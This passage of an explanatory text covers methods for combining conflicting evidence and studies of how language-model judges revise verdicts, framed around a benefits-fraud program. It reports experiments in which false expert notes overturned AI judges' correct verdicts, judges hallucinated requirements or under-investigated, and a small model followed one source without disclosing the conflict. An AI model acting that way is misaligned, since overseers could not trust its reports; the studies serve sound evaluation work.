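On this view, the remedy is to allow for a doctor being wrong. Suppose each doctor's opinion has a 5% chance of being worthless. Each opinion then leaves 0.05 undecided, and its other numbers shrink by 5%. With this change, Dempster's rule no longer produces the absurd result. It gives 0.48 to a tumour, 0.48 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis, and leaves 0.03 undecided.

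Another reply is that the rule is meant for combining constraints. If there is only one film that two friends would both watch, they will see it, even if it is a distant second choice for both. Doctors' opinions are not constraints of this kind, because a doctor who dismisses a diagnosis can be mistaken.

The replies are convincing about the arithmetic, but they put a heavy burden on whoever supplies the numbers. The degree of conflict in Zadeh's example is 0.9999, and a program that reported only "meningitis: 1" would hide the best reason to distrust its answer. Yager's rule gives meningitis 0.0001 and leaves the rest undecided. This warns the reader better but loses the information that both doctors suspect something other than meningitis.

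#### When the theory is worth using

Dempster-Shafer theory is most useful when evidence supports a group of hypotheses without favouring any one of them. In an example from Gordon and Shortliffe, a patient's jaundice might be due to hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One observation supports a cause inside the liver to degree 0.6. The program assigns this 0.6 to "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without dividing it between the two, and leaves the other 0.4 undecided. In the benefits office, a tax match could similarly support "hid income or misread the form".

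This flexibility can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each new hypothesis. Four causes of jaundice form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and Gordon and Shortliffe call the implications of handling 600 diseases this way "harrowing". For a yes-or-no question, two totals in decibans are simpler to keep, contain the same information, and are easier to check.

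#### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, is a related method that builds in the prior. An opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate. Its probability is

belief + base rate × uncertainty

A program can calculate an opinion from counts. With *r* observations for a statement and *s* against it, belief is usually *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Eight observations on each side give belief and disbelief of 0.44 and uncertainty of 0.11. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. If the base rate is 50%, the probability is 50% in both cases, but the opinions differ.

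The method suits repeated observations of the same kind, such as checks on whether a source was right. If an employer confirmed three of four photographed payslips, belief that such a payslip is genuine would be 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.33. After 750 confirmations in 1,000 checks, belief would be 0.75, with almost no uncertainty. The method is less suitable for the benefits file as a whole, because simple counting would give a payslip and a neighbour's remark the same weight.

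### Rules for referring a case

A simple rule could be to refer a case to an official when the evidence on each side totals at least 10 decibans. The first claimant's file, with totals of 19 and 17, qualifies. This rule avoids the main fault of CanVIG-UK's limits because it uses the total weight of the evidence, not the number of contrary items.

A second rule is to remove each finding in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the agency treats a probability above 50% as grounds for suspicion. These are the results for the first claimant:

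| Finding removed | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Tax match | 1% |
| Unexplained deposits | 4% |
| Payslip | 64% |
| Employer's letter | 47% |

The payslip is the only item whose removal takes the probability above 50%, so the verdict depends on it. The program should refer the case and tell the official to check the payslip first.

The range from 1% to 64% shows how much depends on single findings, but not how likely any of them is to be wrong. Under the error model for the photographed payslip, there was a 26% chance that the payslip was uninformative, given the other evidence. A call to the employer that settled the matter would therefore have about a one in four chance of raising the probability of guilt to 64%. Otherwise, the probability of guilt would be about 15%.

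Removing one finding at a time can also miss a shared fault. The payslip and the letter come from the same employer, who may have agreed to help the claimant. With both removed, the probability of guilt is 90%. A shared fault can also count against the claimant. For example, a credit agency may have copied a mistaken wage record from the tax database. Removing only the original would then change nothing, because the copy would remain. The program should therefore remove all findings from the same source together.

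Neither rule detects missing evidence, as these examples show:

| File | At least 10 decibans on each side? | Does removing one finding change the verdict? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four findings | Yes | Yes | Refer, and check the payslip first |
| Tax match only, no other searches (69%) | No | Yes | Search, then apply the rules again |
| Tax match and a second finding just as strong, no other searches (98%) | No | No | Search, then apply the rules again |
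| Nobody searched (10%) | No | No | Search |
| Proper searches found nothing (4%) | No | No | Close the case |
| Four findings of +10 and one of −12 (99%) | Yes | No | Refer if the decision would harm the claimant |

The third file is the most dangerous. The program is 98% confident and has found no conflict, but only because nobody has looked for a payslip or a letter. A complete set of rules must therefore first check that the program has made the required searches. If it can't complete one, for instance because the employer doesn't answer, the case should go to an official before the agency takes any money away.

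The two rules disagree on the last file. No single mistake would overturn a verdict based on four strong findings, so a second look will rarely change it. For a minor decision that is easy to reverse, the agency could reasonably rely on the second rule alone. Before stopping somebody's payments, it should refer the case if either rule applies.

### What review costs

Reviews take time, and an agency can't send every file to an official. A review is worth its cost if

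(program's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a mistake > cost of the review

Suppose the program would close the first claimant's case, with a 15% chance of being wrong. An official who phones the employer would be wrong 5% of the time, and a mistake costs £2,000, including any harm to the claimant. The review is worth £200 because it cuts the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points. For the claimant with the empty file, the program has a 10% chance of being wrong. An official who reads the same empty file will do no better, so that review is worth nothing until somebody searches for the missing evidence. A program that referred cases by confidence alone would treat the two almost alike, because its confidence is 85% in the first case and 90% in the second.

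The number of referrals need not be large. With the frequencies in the benefits case, and proper searches for everyone, about 23 in 1,000 claimants would have at least 10 decibans on each side. For a million claimants, that is 23,000 reviews. At half an hour per review, the work would require about seven full-time officials. The agency would refer more cases if the findings were less reliable or if it also used the second rule.

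Genetics laboratories must also choose which uncertain variants to follow up. Mighton and colleagues suggest giving priority to the high subclass, because follow-up is labour-intensive and between 75% and 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign. This is sensible when variants differ only in their net score, but it puts conflicted variants near the back of the queue, even when repeating a single test could resolve the conflict.

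#### Tired reviewers and long queues

Much of the research on referral treats reviewers as if they never got tired. *Operating Imperfect AI* (early 2026), a typical example, models when to pass cases to people who already have a backlog, but it assumes that their work is perfect and constant and leaves fatigue to later research.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual workload was 50. Their program accounts for how hard a case is and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. It refers hard cases while the reviewer is fresh and decides more of them itself after the reviewer has handled many.

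On four collections of images, this method was more accurate than existing ones at every level of referral that Zhang and colleagues compared. But they simulated the reviewers, assuming that accuracy rises briefly as a reviewer warms up and then falls along a smooth curve, with no recovery until the next session. The results show that tracking fatigue helps if people tire in roughly this way, but an agency can't use them to work out how many benefits files an official can read before making more mistakes.

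The rule can also depend directly on the backlog. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) combines learning about requests with managing the queue, and gives errors in its estimates more weight when the backlog is longer. This makes sense for customer service, where a long wait is itself a harm. In a benefits office, it could mean that the program decides a claimant's case on a busy Monday but refers an identical one on a quiet Friday. When officials are overloaded, it is fairer to keep paying the claimant and let the case wait. If the backlog keeps growing, the agency should open fewer investigations.

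#### How referral affects the reviewer

Simulations of referral usually assume that a person who receives a case will judge it as if no program had been involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure, working from written case descriptions. The condition can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them.

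The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, one group saw all of the program's predictions, including the wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm. Jabbour and colleagues chose these using the correct diagnoses, so the program withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, a better selection than any real system could make.

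For the conditions where the program was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Withholding the predictions brought accuracy partway back up, but clinicians then missed needed treatment more often than when they worked alone. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Some of them may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

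A referral in the benefits office could have a similar effect. If the program withholds its verdict on a file with conflicting evidence, an official might assume that the case against the claimant is weak, or that the file is suspicious. Jabbour and colleagues didn't tell the clinicians why the prediction was missing, so they didn't test a referral that names the conflicting documents, which might reduce guessing.

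The mix of referred cases matters too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common referral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred around 10% of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. Programs tend to be less sure about a class they have rarely seen, so reviewers get far more of it than they would in a random sample.

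In a second experiment, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who received mostly smooth or mostly non-smooth galaxies made more mistakes on the more common kind than people who received a balanced set did. Pesenti and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect a mixture, so after a long run of smooth galaxies they start to doubt their judgment and call some of them not smooth. This explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and results from classifying galaxies may not apply to decisions about people's income.

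If officials react in the same way, the first referral rule could harm the people it is meant to protect. Of the 23 conflicted files per 1,000 claimants, 19 belong to honest people and 4 to people who hid income. An official who clears many files in a row may begin to feel too lenient and find somebody guilty to compensate. The agency could tell officials what mix to expect. It could also add files whose correct answers it already knows, to check whether officials become less accurate during a long run of honest claimants.

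## How language-model judges weigh evidence against their first answer

Both referral rules depend on the weight of each finding. When a language model weighs the findings, its response can also depend on things that are not evidence, such as whether it has already given an answer. Experiments have found that a model is too slow to give up its first answer when it can see that answer, but often too quick to switch when it is told that somebody disagrees.

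### When a model can see its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the two errors separately. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 of these questions. A second prompt then told it that another language model had also answered, and gave this adviser's stated accuracy (from 50% to 100%). The experimenters had invented the adviser, so they could control its answer, which agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was hidden. Gemma then gave a final answer.

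The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said. The experimenters could record Gemma's first answer and then remove it because a language model has no memory of an earlier answer unless the prompt includes it.

The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. The raw figures were too extreme, so they divided the log-odds by 3.3, the number that best matched confidence to accuracy. This turns raw odds of 1,000 to 1 into about 8 to 1.

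The last column of this table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. The 12% follows from the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report.

| Adviser's answer | Gemma's first answer | Share of answers changed | Confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | About 12% | 0 points |
| Blank | Visible | 0% | +21 points |
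| Same | Hidden | Almost 0% | +5 points |
| Same | Visible | 0% | +9 points |
| Opposite | Hidden | 85% | −30 points |
| Opposite | Visible | 39% | +9 points |

Gemma was 21 points too confident when it was shown its own answer, which gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, contradiction left Gemma 30 points less confident than it should have been. In the last row, where the answer was visible and contradicted, the two errors largely offset each other. The same conditions occur in an ordinary chat, because the model's earlier answer is still visible when the user objects. Testing the model only under those conditions would show its confidence to be nearly right on average and miss both errors.

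With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. With the answer visible, opposing advice still had twice the effect Bayes' rule prescribes, after a correction for the boost in confidence from seeing it.

The size of the error is easier to see in decibans. If an adviser is right with probability *r* on a two-way question, a contradiction multiplies the odds of the first answer by (1 − *r*)/*r*. Gemma should therefore switch only if its confidence was below *r*. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence at which it actually switched half the time, with its first answer hidden:

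| Adviser's accuracy | Gemma should switch below | Gemma mostly switched below | Correct weight of the contradiction | Weight implied by Gemma's switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 0 decibans | −5 decibans |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | −2 decibans | −11 decibans |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | −4 decibans | −14 decibans |

Although the prompt described 50% accuracy as no better than chance, Gemma gave the contradiction about as much weight as a finding that is three times as likely when the first answer is wrong as when it is right.

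Several further experiments tested why Gemma is less likely to change an answer it can see. It was not simply copying the visible answer, because when the experimenters replaced its correct answer to an easy question with a wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place. The effect also persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. But it disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

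That suggests telling the judge that its earlier verdict came from somebody else, but I wouldn't rely on this. Xiao and Yu tried something similar with failed search steps, and it made no detectable difference. It is simpler to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt. A benefits program that flagged a claimant in March and receives a payslip in April should judge the whole file again without the March verdict. This removes only one of the two errors, however, since Gemma overreacted to contradiction most when its answer was hidden.

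Kumaran and colleagues also found both errors in GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but it didn't expose the probabilities needed for the other comparison. All of these models are well behind current ones. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports a bias towards earlier choices that may be weaker in larger models but grows when an agent perceives itself to be in control. An agency that gives its program more autonomy should therefore check for this bias again.

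People tend to make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Researchers score advice-taking from 0, for keeping one's own estimate, to 1, for adopting the adviser's. Averaging the two estimates scores 0.5 and is often the best policy. In one of the experiments in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the mean score was 0.24. So if a model and an official read the same objection, the model might give it too much weight and the official too little.

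### A false note given to judges that can check

Gemma could not look up a latitude. A judge that can check the facts ought to be harder to sway, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is. The judges in the study decided whether another AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records between databases, sorting files, fixing a software bug or answering a research question from the web. They had the full record of the agent's work and tools to inspect the result. Each of the five datasets had an independent way to establish the right verdict.

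Brown and colleagues had each judge assess each item three times and took the majority verdict. They then ran the judge three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a conclusion, which always contradicted the judge's majority verdict. A change is harmful if a correct verdict becomes wrong, and helpful if a wrong verdict becomes correct. They divide the number of harmful changes by the number of verdicts that were correct without the added sentence, so mistakes the judge had already made don't count against it.

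These are the results for all five datasets together, calculated from their counts:

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76% | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72% | 55% | 68% |
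| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 75% | 67% | 75% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when notes targeted its correct verdicts. An agency that chose a judge by its accuracy without notes could pick the one that is easiest to sway. Losses also varied a lot between tasks. Qwen lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks, while Sonnet lost 3% on software bugs. Sonnet had produced the bug fixes, and bias toward its own work may have made its verdicts harder to change.

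Following the note can be reasonable, because the judge can't tell that it is false and an expert's opinion is evidence. By the rule for two-way questions, a judge that is 75% sure should give way to an expert who is right 90% of the time. But some of the judges had checked the facts and were much surer. Without the note, one judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the new database and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the note moved the judge by about 24 decibans, which would be right for an expert who is wrong about once in 230 reviews, but the note included no such track record.

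Even a much weaker note overturned 8% of correct verdicts. Its writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished.

#### How the verdicts changed

To sort the harmful changes into three kinds, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each judge's record with and without the note and then vote.

A judge that over-trusts the note investigates about as thoroughly as it would without the note and reaches the same conclusion, but then reverses it, as in the database case. Sometimes it justifies the reversal with a flaw it would otherwise have excused. For example, one research answer cited a web page in a footnote without linking to it, and the judge counted the missing link as a failure only when it had the note.

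A judge hallucinates when it invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work because it assumed the official check would look at a different copy of them.

In under-investigation, the judge stops investigating early. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that. A judge given no note about the work made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When given a note praising the work, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

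Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open-weight judges had a more even mix. Opus's own figure deserves some caution because Opus was one of the three models that sorted the changes, and it broke ties. Better searching would not have prevented most of the Claude judges' harmful changes. In the benefits office, the equivalent is a program that reads the payslip, accepts that it explains the wages, and still flags the claimant because an investigator was suspicious.

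The Claude judges made harmful changes more often when they took more steps, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For the open-weight judges, the correlation was negative. The Claude results don't support just telling a judge to look harder. They also don't prove that checking makes a judge more suggestible, because hard cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn.

#### What kind of note does the damage

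To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues had Sonnet mark the types of error present in failed work, then gave it notes about the types it had left unmarked. Sonnet went on to mark 65% of these types when the note said they were present and 22% when the note only flagged them for checking. The word "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". A claim from a domain expert had about twice the effect of the same claim from an earlier AI judge (80% and 38%). Naming a reviewer without saying what the reviewer thought had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

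An investigator who wants the program to check something should therefore write "check whether these wages fall in the claim period" instead of "this claimant hid income". A note in the middle of the agent's record had about half as much effect as one in the judge's main instructions or in a final message.

Notes that condemned the work usually overturned more correct verdicts than notes that praised it. On the web research tasks, for instance, condemning notes overturned 53% of correct verdicts and praising notes 14%. The software bugs were the exception, with 21% for condemning notes and 36% for praising ones. Brown and colleagues suspect that passing tests in the agent's record made those judges less willing to abandon a "pass". Condemning notes may not have the stronger effect in a fraud program, but its designers should check, because most of the notes it receives will be accusations.

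### Why ignoring every earlier opinion is no cure

The obvious repair is to tell the judge to disregard what anyone else has concluded. Brown and colleagues tried this on Sonnet, along with three other safeguards. (The starting rates differ somewhat from Sonnet's rates in the main experiment.)

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
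| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Written guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that rejects unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction removed most of the harmful changes and also most of the helpful ones. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often the earlier opinions are right. We can't learn that from the experiment, because its notes contradicted the judge by design.

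We can work out the break-even point. Suppose that the judge is right 75% of the time, an earlier reviewer working independently is right with probability *r*, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing. The reviewer contradicts a correct verdict in 0.75(1 − *r*) of all cases and a wrong one in 0.25*r*. The instruction prevents 13 harmful changes per 100 contradicted correct verdicts, and loses 18 helpful ones per 100 contradicted wrong verdicts. It improves accuracy if

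0.13 × 0.75(1 − r) > 0.18 × 0.25r

which is true when *r* is below about 68%. If the notes are right half the time, the instruction raises accuracy from 72% to about 75%. If they are right 90% of the time, it lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%. In that case the agency would do better to drop the judge and follow the reviewer, who is right more often than the judge with or without the instruction.

These calculations assume that real notes sway Sonnet as much as the invented ones did. The instruction might also work less well in practice, because its designers knew exactly what kind of note it had to counter.

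Some helpful changes don't deserve protecting. Across the four judges, 33% of the helpful changes came from a new, decisive check that the note prompted. In 38%, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had, and in the other 29% it just adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right. Brown and colleagues want a safeguard that keeps the changes supported by evidence and blocks the rest, but none of the four does this.

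A benefits agency can weigh an investigator's opinion more accurately by leaving it out of the judge's prompt. The judge assesses the rest of the file, and the program then adds the opinion as one more finding, weighted by that investigator's record. If the investigator is right 90% of the time for guilty and honest claimants alike, an accusation is worth about +9.5 decibans.

Even this can give a badly wrong probability if the investigator saw the same evidence as the judge. The claimant with all four findings has a 15% probability of guilt, and adding 9.5 decibans for the investigator's accusation raises it to 61%. But if the investigator looked only at the tax match and the deposits, the program has already counted that evidence, and the right figure is still 15%. The program should therefore record what each earlier reviewer saw. If the investigator also telephoned the employer, the employer's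 answer should be added to the file as a separate finding, and the investigator's opinion can then be left out.

### Contrary facts and withdrawn facts

Gemma's adviser and the false notes were opinions. Other experiments give models new facts, and the results are less uniform.

*AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM theory of belief revision, a set of rules from the 1980s under which, roughly, a rational reasoner accepts new information, stays consistent and gives up no more beliefs than necessary. Across 2,400 invented reasoning problems, seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they also changed beliefs that it didn't affect. After several revisions in a row, they also held on to information that had been retracted. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at a single revision but deteriorated faster over a series.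 This fits Kumaran and colleagues' account of models revising their answers both too much and too little. When a claimant's file changes repeatedly, it is safer to start a new conversation with the current list of findings than to keep correcting the old one.

A retraction is a useful test because it has a definite correct weight. Retracting a finding worth +13 decibans should lower the total by 13 and do nothing more. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5. The rule is to choose whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. B has priority, so the answer is B. When the experimenters withdraw the statement that B has priority, the answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

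The models had all answered correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, they were right only 46.7% of the time in cases like this one, where the correct answer stayed the same, compared with 93.1% when the retraction changed it. Many apparently treated "B no longer has priority" as "B is ruled out". In the terms used here, they gave a negative weight to the loss of a positive finding. A fraud program with the same fault might clear a guilty claimant because one of two independent wage records turned out to belong to someone else with the same name.

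Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across four tasks, not much more than the 1.4 points from a general request to be accurate. Training on examples helped much more, but mostly on the kind of task the examples came from. The pattern didn't hold on a task about tracking changing situations, where the models did slightly worse when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay the same (64.5%). None of the ten models had more than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may well do better.

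Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found a weak response to contrary facts where Kumaran and colleagues had found a strong response to contrary advice. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked for a confidence. These are GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions:

| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
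|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage plus contradicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradicting passage | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage about something else | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Adding contradictions to a correct passage barely changed GPT-4o's confidence. An irrelevant passage, which should have had no effect, lowered it slightly more than a passage that contradicted the right answer.

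Ignoring the contradictions did little harm to accuracy here. Kim and colleagues think the models could filter out the false sentences because their training had already covered much of the science. Training doesn't cover the facts about a particular claimant, so it can't help a model decide whether the payslip or the tax record is right.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which overreacted to an adviser's contradiction in one and hardly reacted to contradicting sentences in the other. The tasks differ in too many ways to say exactly why. But an agency that has measured how a model responds to one kind of counter-evidence can't assume it will respond the same way to another kind.

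### Testing one's own judge

The most direct test is to run the same case with and without a contrary item, then compare the change in the judge's confidence with the item's calculated weight. For this, the agency needs files with known contents and findings whose frequencies it has counted. It should give the judge the full text of each item. Otherwise the results will reflect both how the judge weighs evidence and how it searches for it, and Jhaveri and colleagues have shown how one-sided a model's own tests can be.

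The benefits case supplies some examples:

| Item added | Already in the file | Correct probability of guilt before | Correct probability after | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | Tax match, deposits, letter | 64% | 15% | −10 decibans |
| Tax match | Deposits, payslip, letter | 1% | 15% | +13 decibans |
| Neighbour's vague remark in the claimant's favour | Tax match, deposits, letter | 64% | 59% | −1 deciban |
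| Irrelevant letter about parking | Tax match, deposits, letter | 64% | 64% | 0 |

The payslip is evidence against a guilty verdict, and the tax match is evidence against an innocent one, so the test covers both directions. *DERELAB* (2026), a set of generated reasoning problems, also tests both directions. Within one conversation, it compares a model's accuracy on updates that weaken a hypothesis the model accepts with its accuracy on updates that strengthen it, and treats a consistent gap as confirmation bias. It also includes neutral updates, like the parking letter. Without them, a judge that reacts to any new text could be mistaken for one that responds to counter-evidence.

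The ratio for each pair of runs is the change between the two probabilities, after converting both to decibans, divided by the correct change. A judge that goes from 64% to 40% after reading the payslip has moved by −4.3 decibans. Its ratio is 0.43, so it gives the payslip less than half the proper weight. A judge that goes from 64% to 5% has moved by −15.3 decibans, a ratio of 1.5. The judge doesn't have to start at exactly 64%, since only the change matters. For the parking letter, the correct change is zero, so the figure to report is the change itself.

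The ratios for the two directions should stay separate because averaging them can hide errors in both. For example, a judge that scores 0.4 on evidence for the claimant and 1.6 on evidence against has a perfect average of 1.0.

Rounding hides large differences in evidence between probabilities near 0% or 100%. The step from 99% to 99.9% is 10 decibans, the same weight as the payslip. The tax match in the table starts from 1%, so the judge should report odds, or percentages to at least one decimal place. If the model exposes its answer probabilities, the agency can use those too, after calibrating them as Kumaran and colleagues did.

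#### Order, earlier answers and notes

Each file then needs a few more runs. In two of them, the documents are the same but the payslip comes first in one and last in the other. The findings are the same, so the probability should be too. In the other runs, the judge answers before it receives the payslip, then answers again with the payslip, once with its first answer visible and once with it hidden. Any difference between the two later answers is the effect of the judge's own first answer, and the hidden version shows whether the judge gives the payslip itself too much weight.

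Finally, the agency should add an investigator's note that contradicts the verdict, accusing the claimant in some files and clearing them in others. If the investigator saw nothing new, the note should carry no weight. The agency should count separately how many correct verdicts the judge overturns and how many wrong ones it corrects, as Brown and colleagues do. *Belief Revision* (2024) had already scored models separately on changing a belief when they should and keeping it when they should. With a single accuracy figure, a judge that always gives in could still score well if enough of the test cases called for a change. A judge has to move a file below a 50% threshold when it sees the payslip, but not when it sees the neighbour's remark.

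The runs in which the judge answers twice can also be used for the test by He and colleagues described earlier, which needs no calculated weights. They fit a straight line to the change in belief against the starting belief, and the slope should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, a judge that starts at 90% shifts 8 percentage points further towards guilt than one that starts at 10%. Random error in the first reading lowers the slope, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. The agency should therefore average several first readings, or it may miss a judge that becomes more committed to its first answer.

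Repeats matter for the other measures too. Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when it was given no new information and its earlier answers were hidden. Brown and colleagues ran each case three times for this reason. If the errors in a judge's response typically vary by about 6 decibans from file to file, 100 files will give the average error to within about 1.2 decibans either way, which is enough to detect a judge that gives the payslip 7 decibans instead of 10.

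The remedy depends on the pattern. If the judge gives every kind of finding about twice its proper weight, in both directions, the program can halve the changes. If the result depends on the order of the documents or on a visible first answer, the agency should give the judge all the documents together and leave out the earlier verdict. If only the notes cause errors, the program can weigh them outside the prompt. A correction factor can't fix a judge whose ratios vary widely from file to file, but the agency could still use that judge to list what the documents show and let ordinary code add up the decibans.

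## Getting a model to report a conflict instead of picking a side

A model can give the payslip its proper weight and still leave it out of the report. Noticing that two sources disagree, choosing one, and telling the reader that the other exists are separate steps, and a model can do some without the others. An official who reads "this claimant was working during the claim" can't tell whether the model missed the payslip or read it and didn't mention it.

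### A small model that chose silently

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) looked for these events in a very small language model, a 0.8-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave it 1,500 questions, each with two documents that supported incompatible answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. They told the model to mention any conflict between the documents.

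The model mentioned the conflict in 529 answers, or 35.3%. In 336 of these it left the question open, and in the other 193 it still favoured one document. A further 181 answers broke off too early to judge, and excluding them raises the rate to 40%. Without the instruction, the model mentioned the conflict in about 11% of 1,443 answers. The instruction clearly helped, but most readers would still have seen only one date, with no mention of the other.

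To find out which document the model was following, Assefa and Cho examined its internal state. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each word as a long list of numbers. Assefa and Cho recorded these lists about halfway through the model, at the words where it gave its answer. They averaged the lists from answers that followed the first document, did the same for the second, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a scale, with one document at each end, on which they could place new answers. When they compared an answer that followed one document with an answer that followed the other, the positions on the scale showed which was which 99% of the time, even after they swapped the order of the documents.

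They also pushed the model along this scale by adding to the numbers while it answered. Without a push, 51.5% of answers followed the second document. Pushing one way raised this to 75%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32%. A random push of the same size had almost no effect, so the signal helps cause the choice.

A different signal, in a later layer just before the answer began, predicted whether the model would mention the conflict, but much less reliably. Assefa and Cho tested it on 109 questions that the model couldn't answer without the documents and where it hadn't mentioned the conflict despite the prompt. Pushing the model towards disclosure made it mention the conflict in up to 29 cases. Adding a second push, away from settling on one side, raised this to 46, but 56 answers were still one-sided.

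This is far from a usable remedy. The disclosure result comes from one tiny model and short factual questions, and another language model labelled the answers. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, supported only the findings about how a model chooses and where the two signals appear. The method also requires a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually withhold. Anyone able to change those numbers could also reverse the method to suppress disclosure.

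### "Conflicting evidence" as a verdict

Fact-checking systems can give the model a verdict to choose when evidence conflicts. The dataset *AVeriTeC* (2023) contains 4,568 real claims and adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual verdicts of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". This verdict also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. One such claim was that the USA had succeeded in reducing its greenhouse emissions. Those emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by about 3.4% in 2018.

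That example comes from *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition between seven systems built on small open models. A system earned credit for a claim only if it found adequate evidence and gave the right verdict. The average score was 0.28 on refuted claims and 0.02 on conflicting ones. Only 17 of the 1,000 test claims were conflicting, so the best score on them, 0.06, represents one claim.

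Some teams never used the "conflicting" label. This made sense in the competition, where leaving it out could lose them at most 1.7% of the claims and "refuted" was the right verdict for 72%. An agency that judges its program by overall accuracy creates the same incentive. The systems also missed conflicts in evidence they had already found, so poor searching was not the only problem. In a small sample, people read the retrieved evidence and gave their own verdicts. Where they chose "conflicting", the systems had answered "refuted" 65% of the time.

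A test can also let models answer "conflicting" without measuring whether they use that verdict correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) gave two small models this option but calculated accuracy only on refuted claims, where "conflicting" always counts as a mistake.

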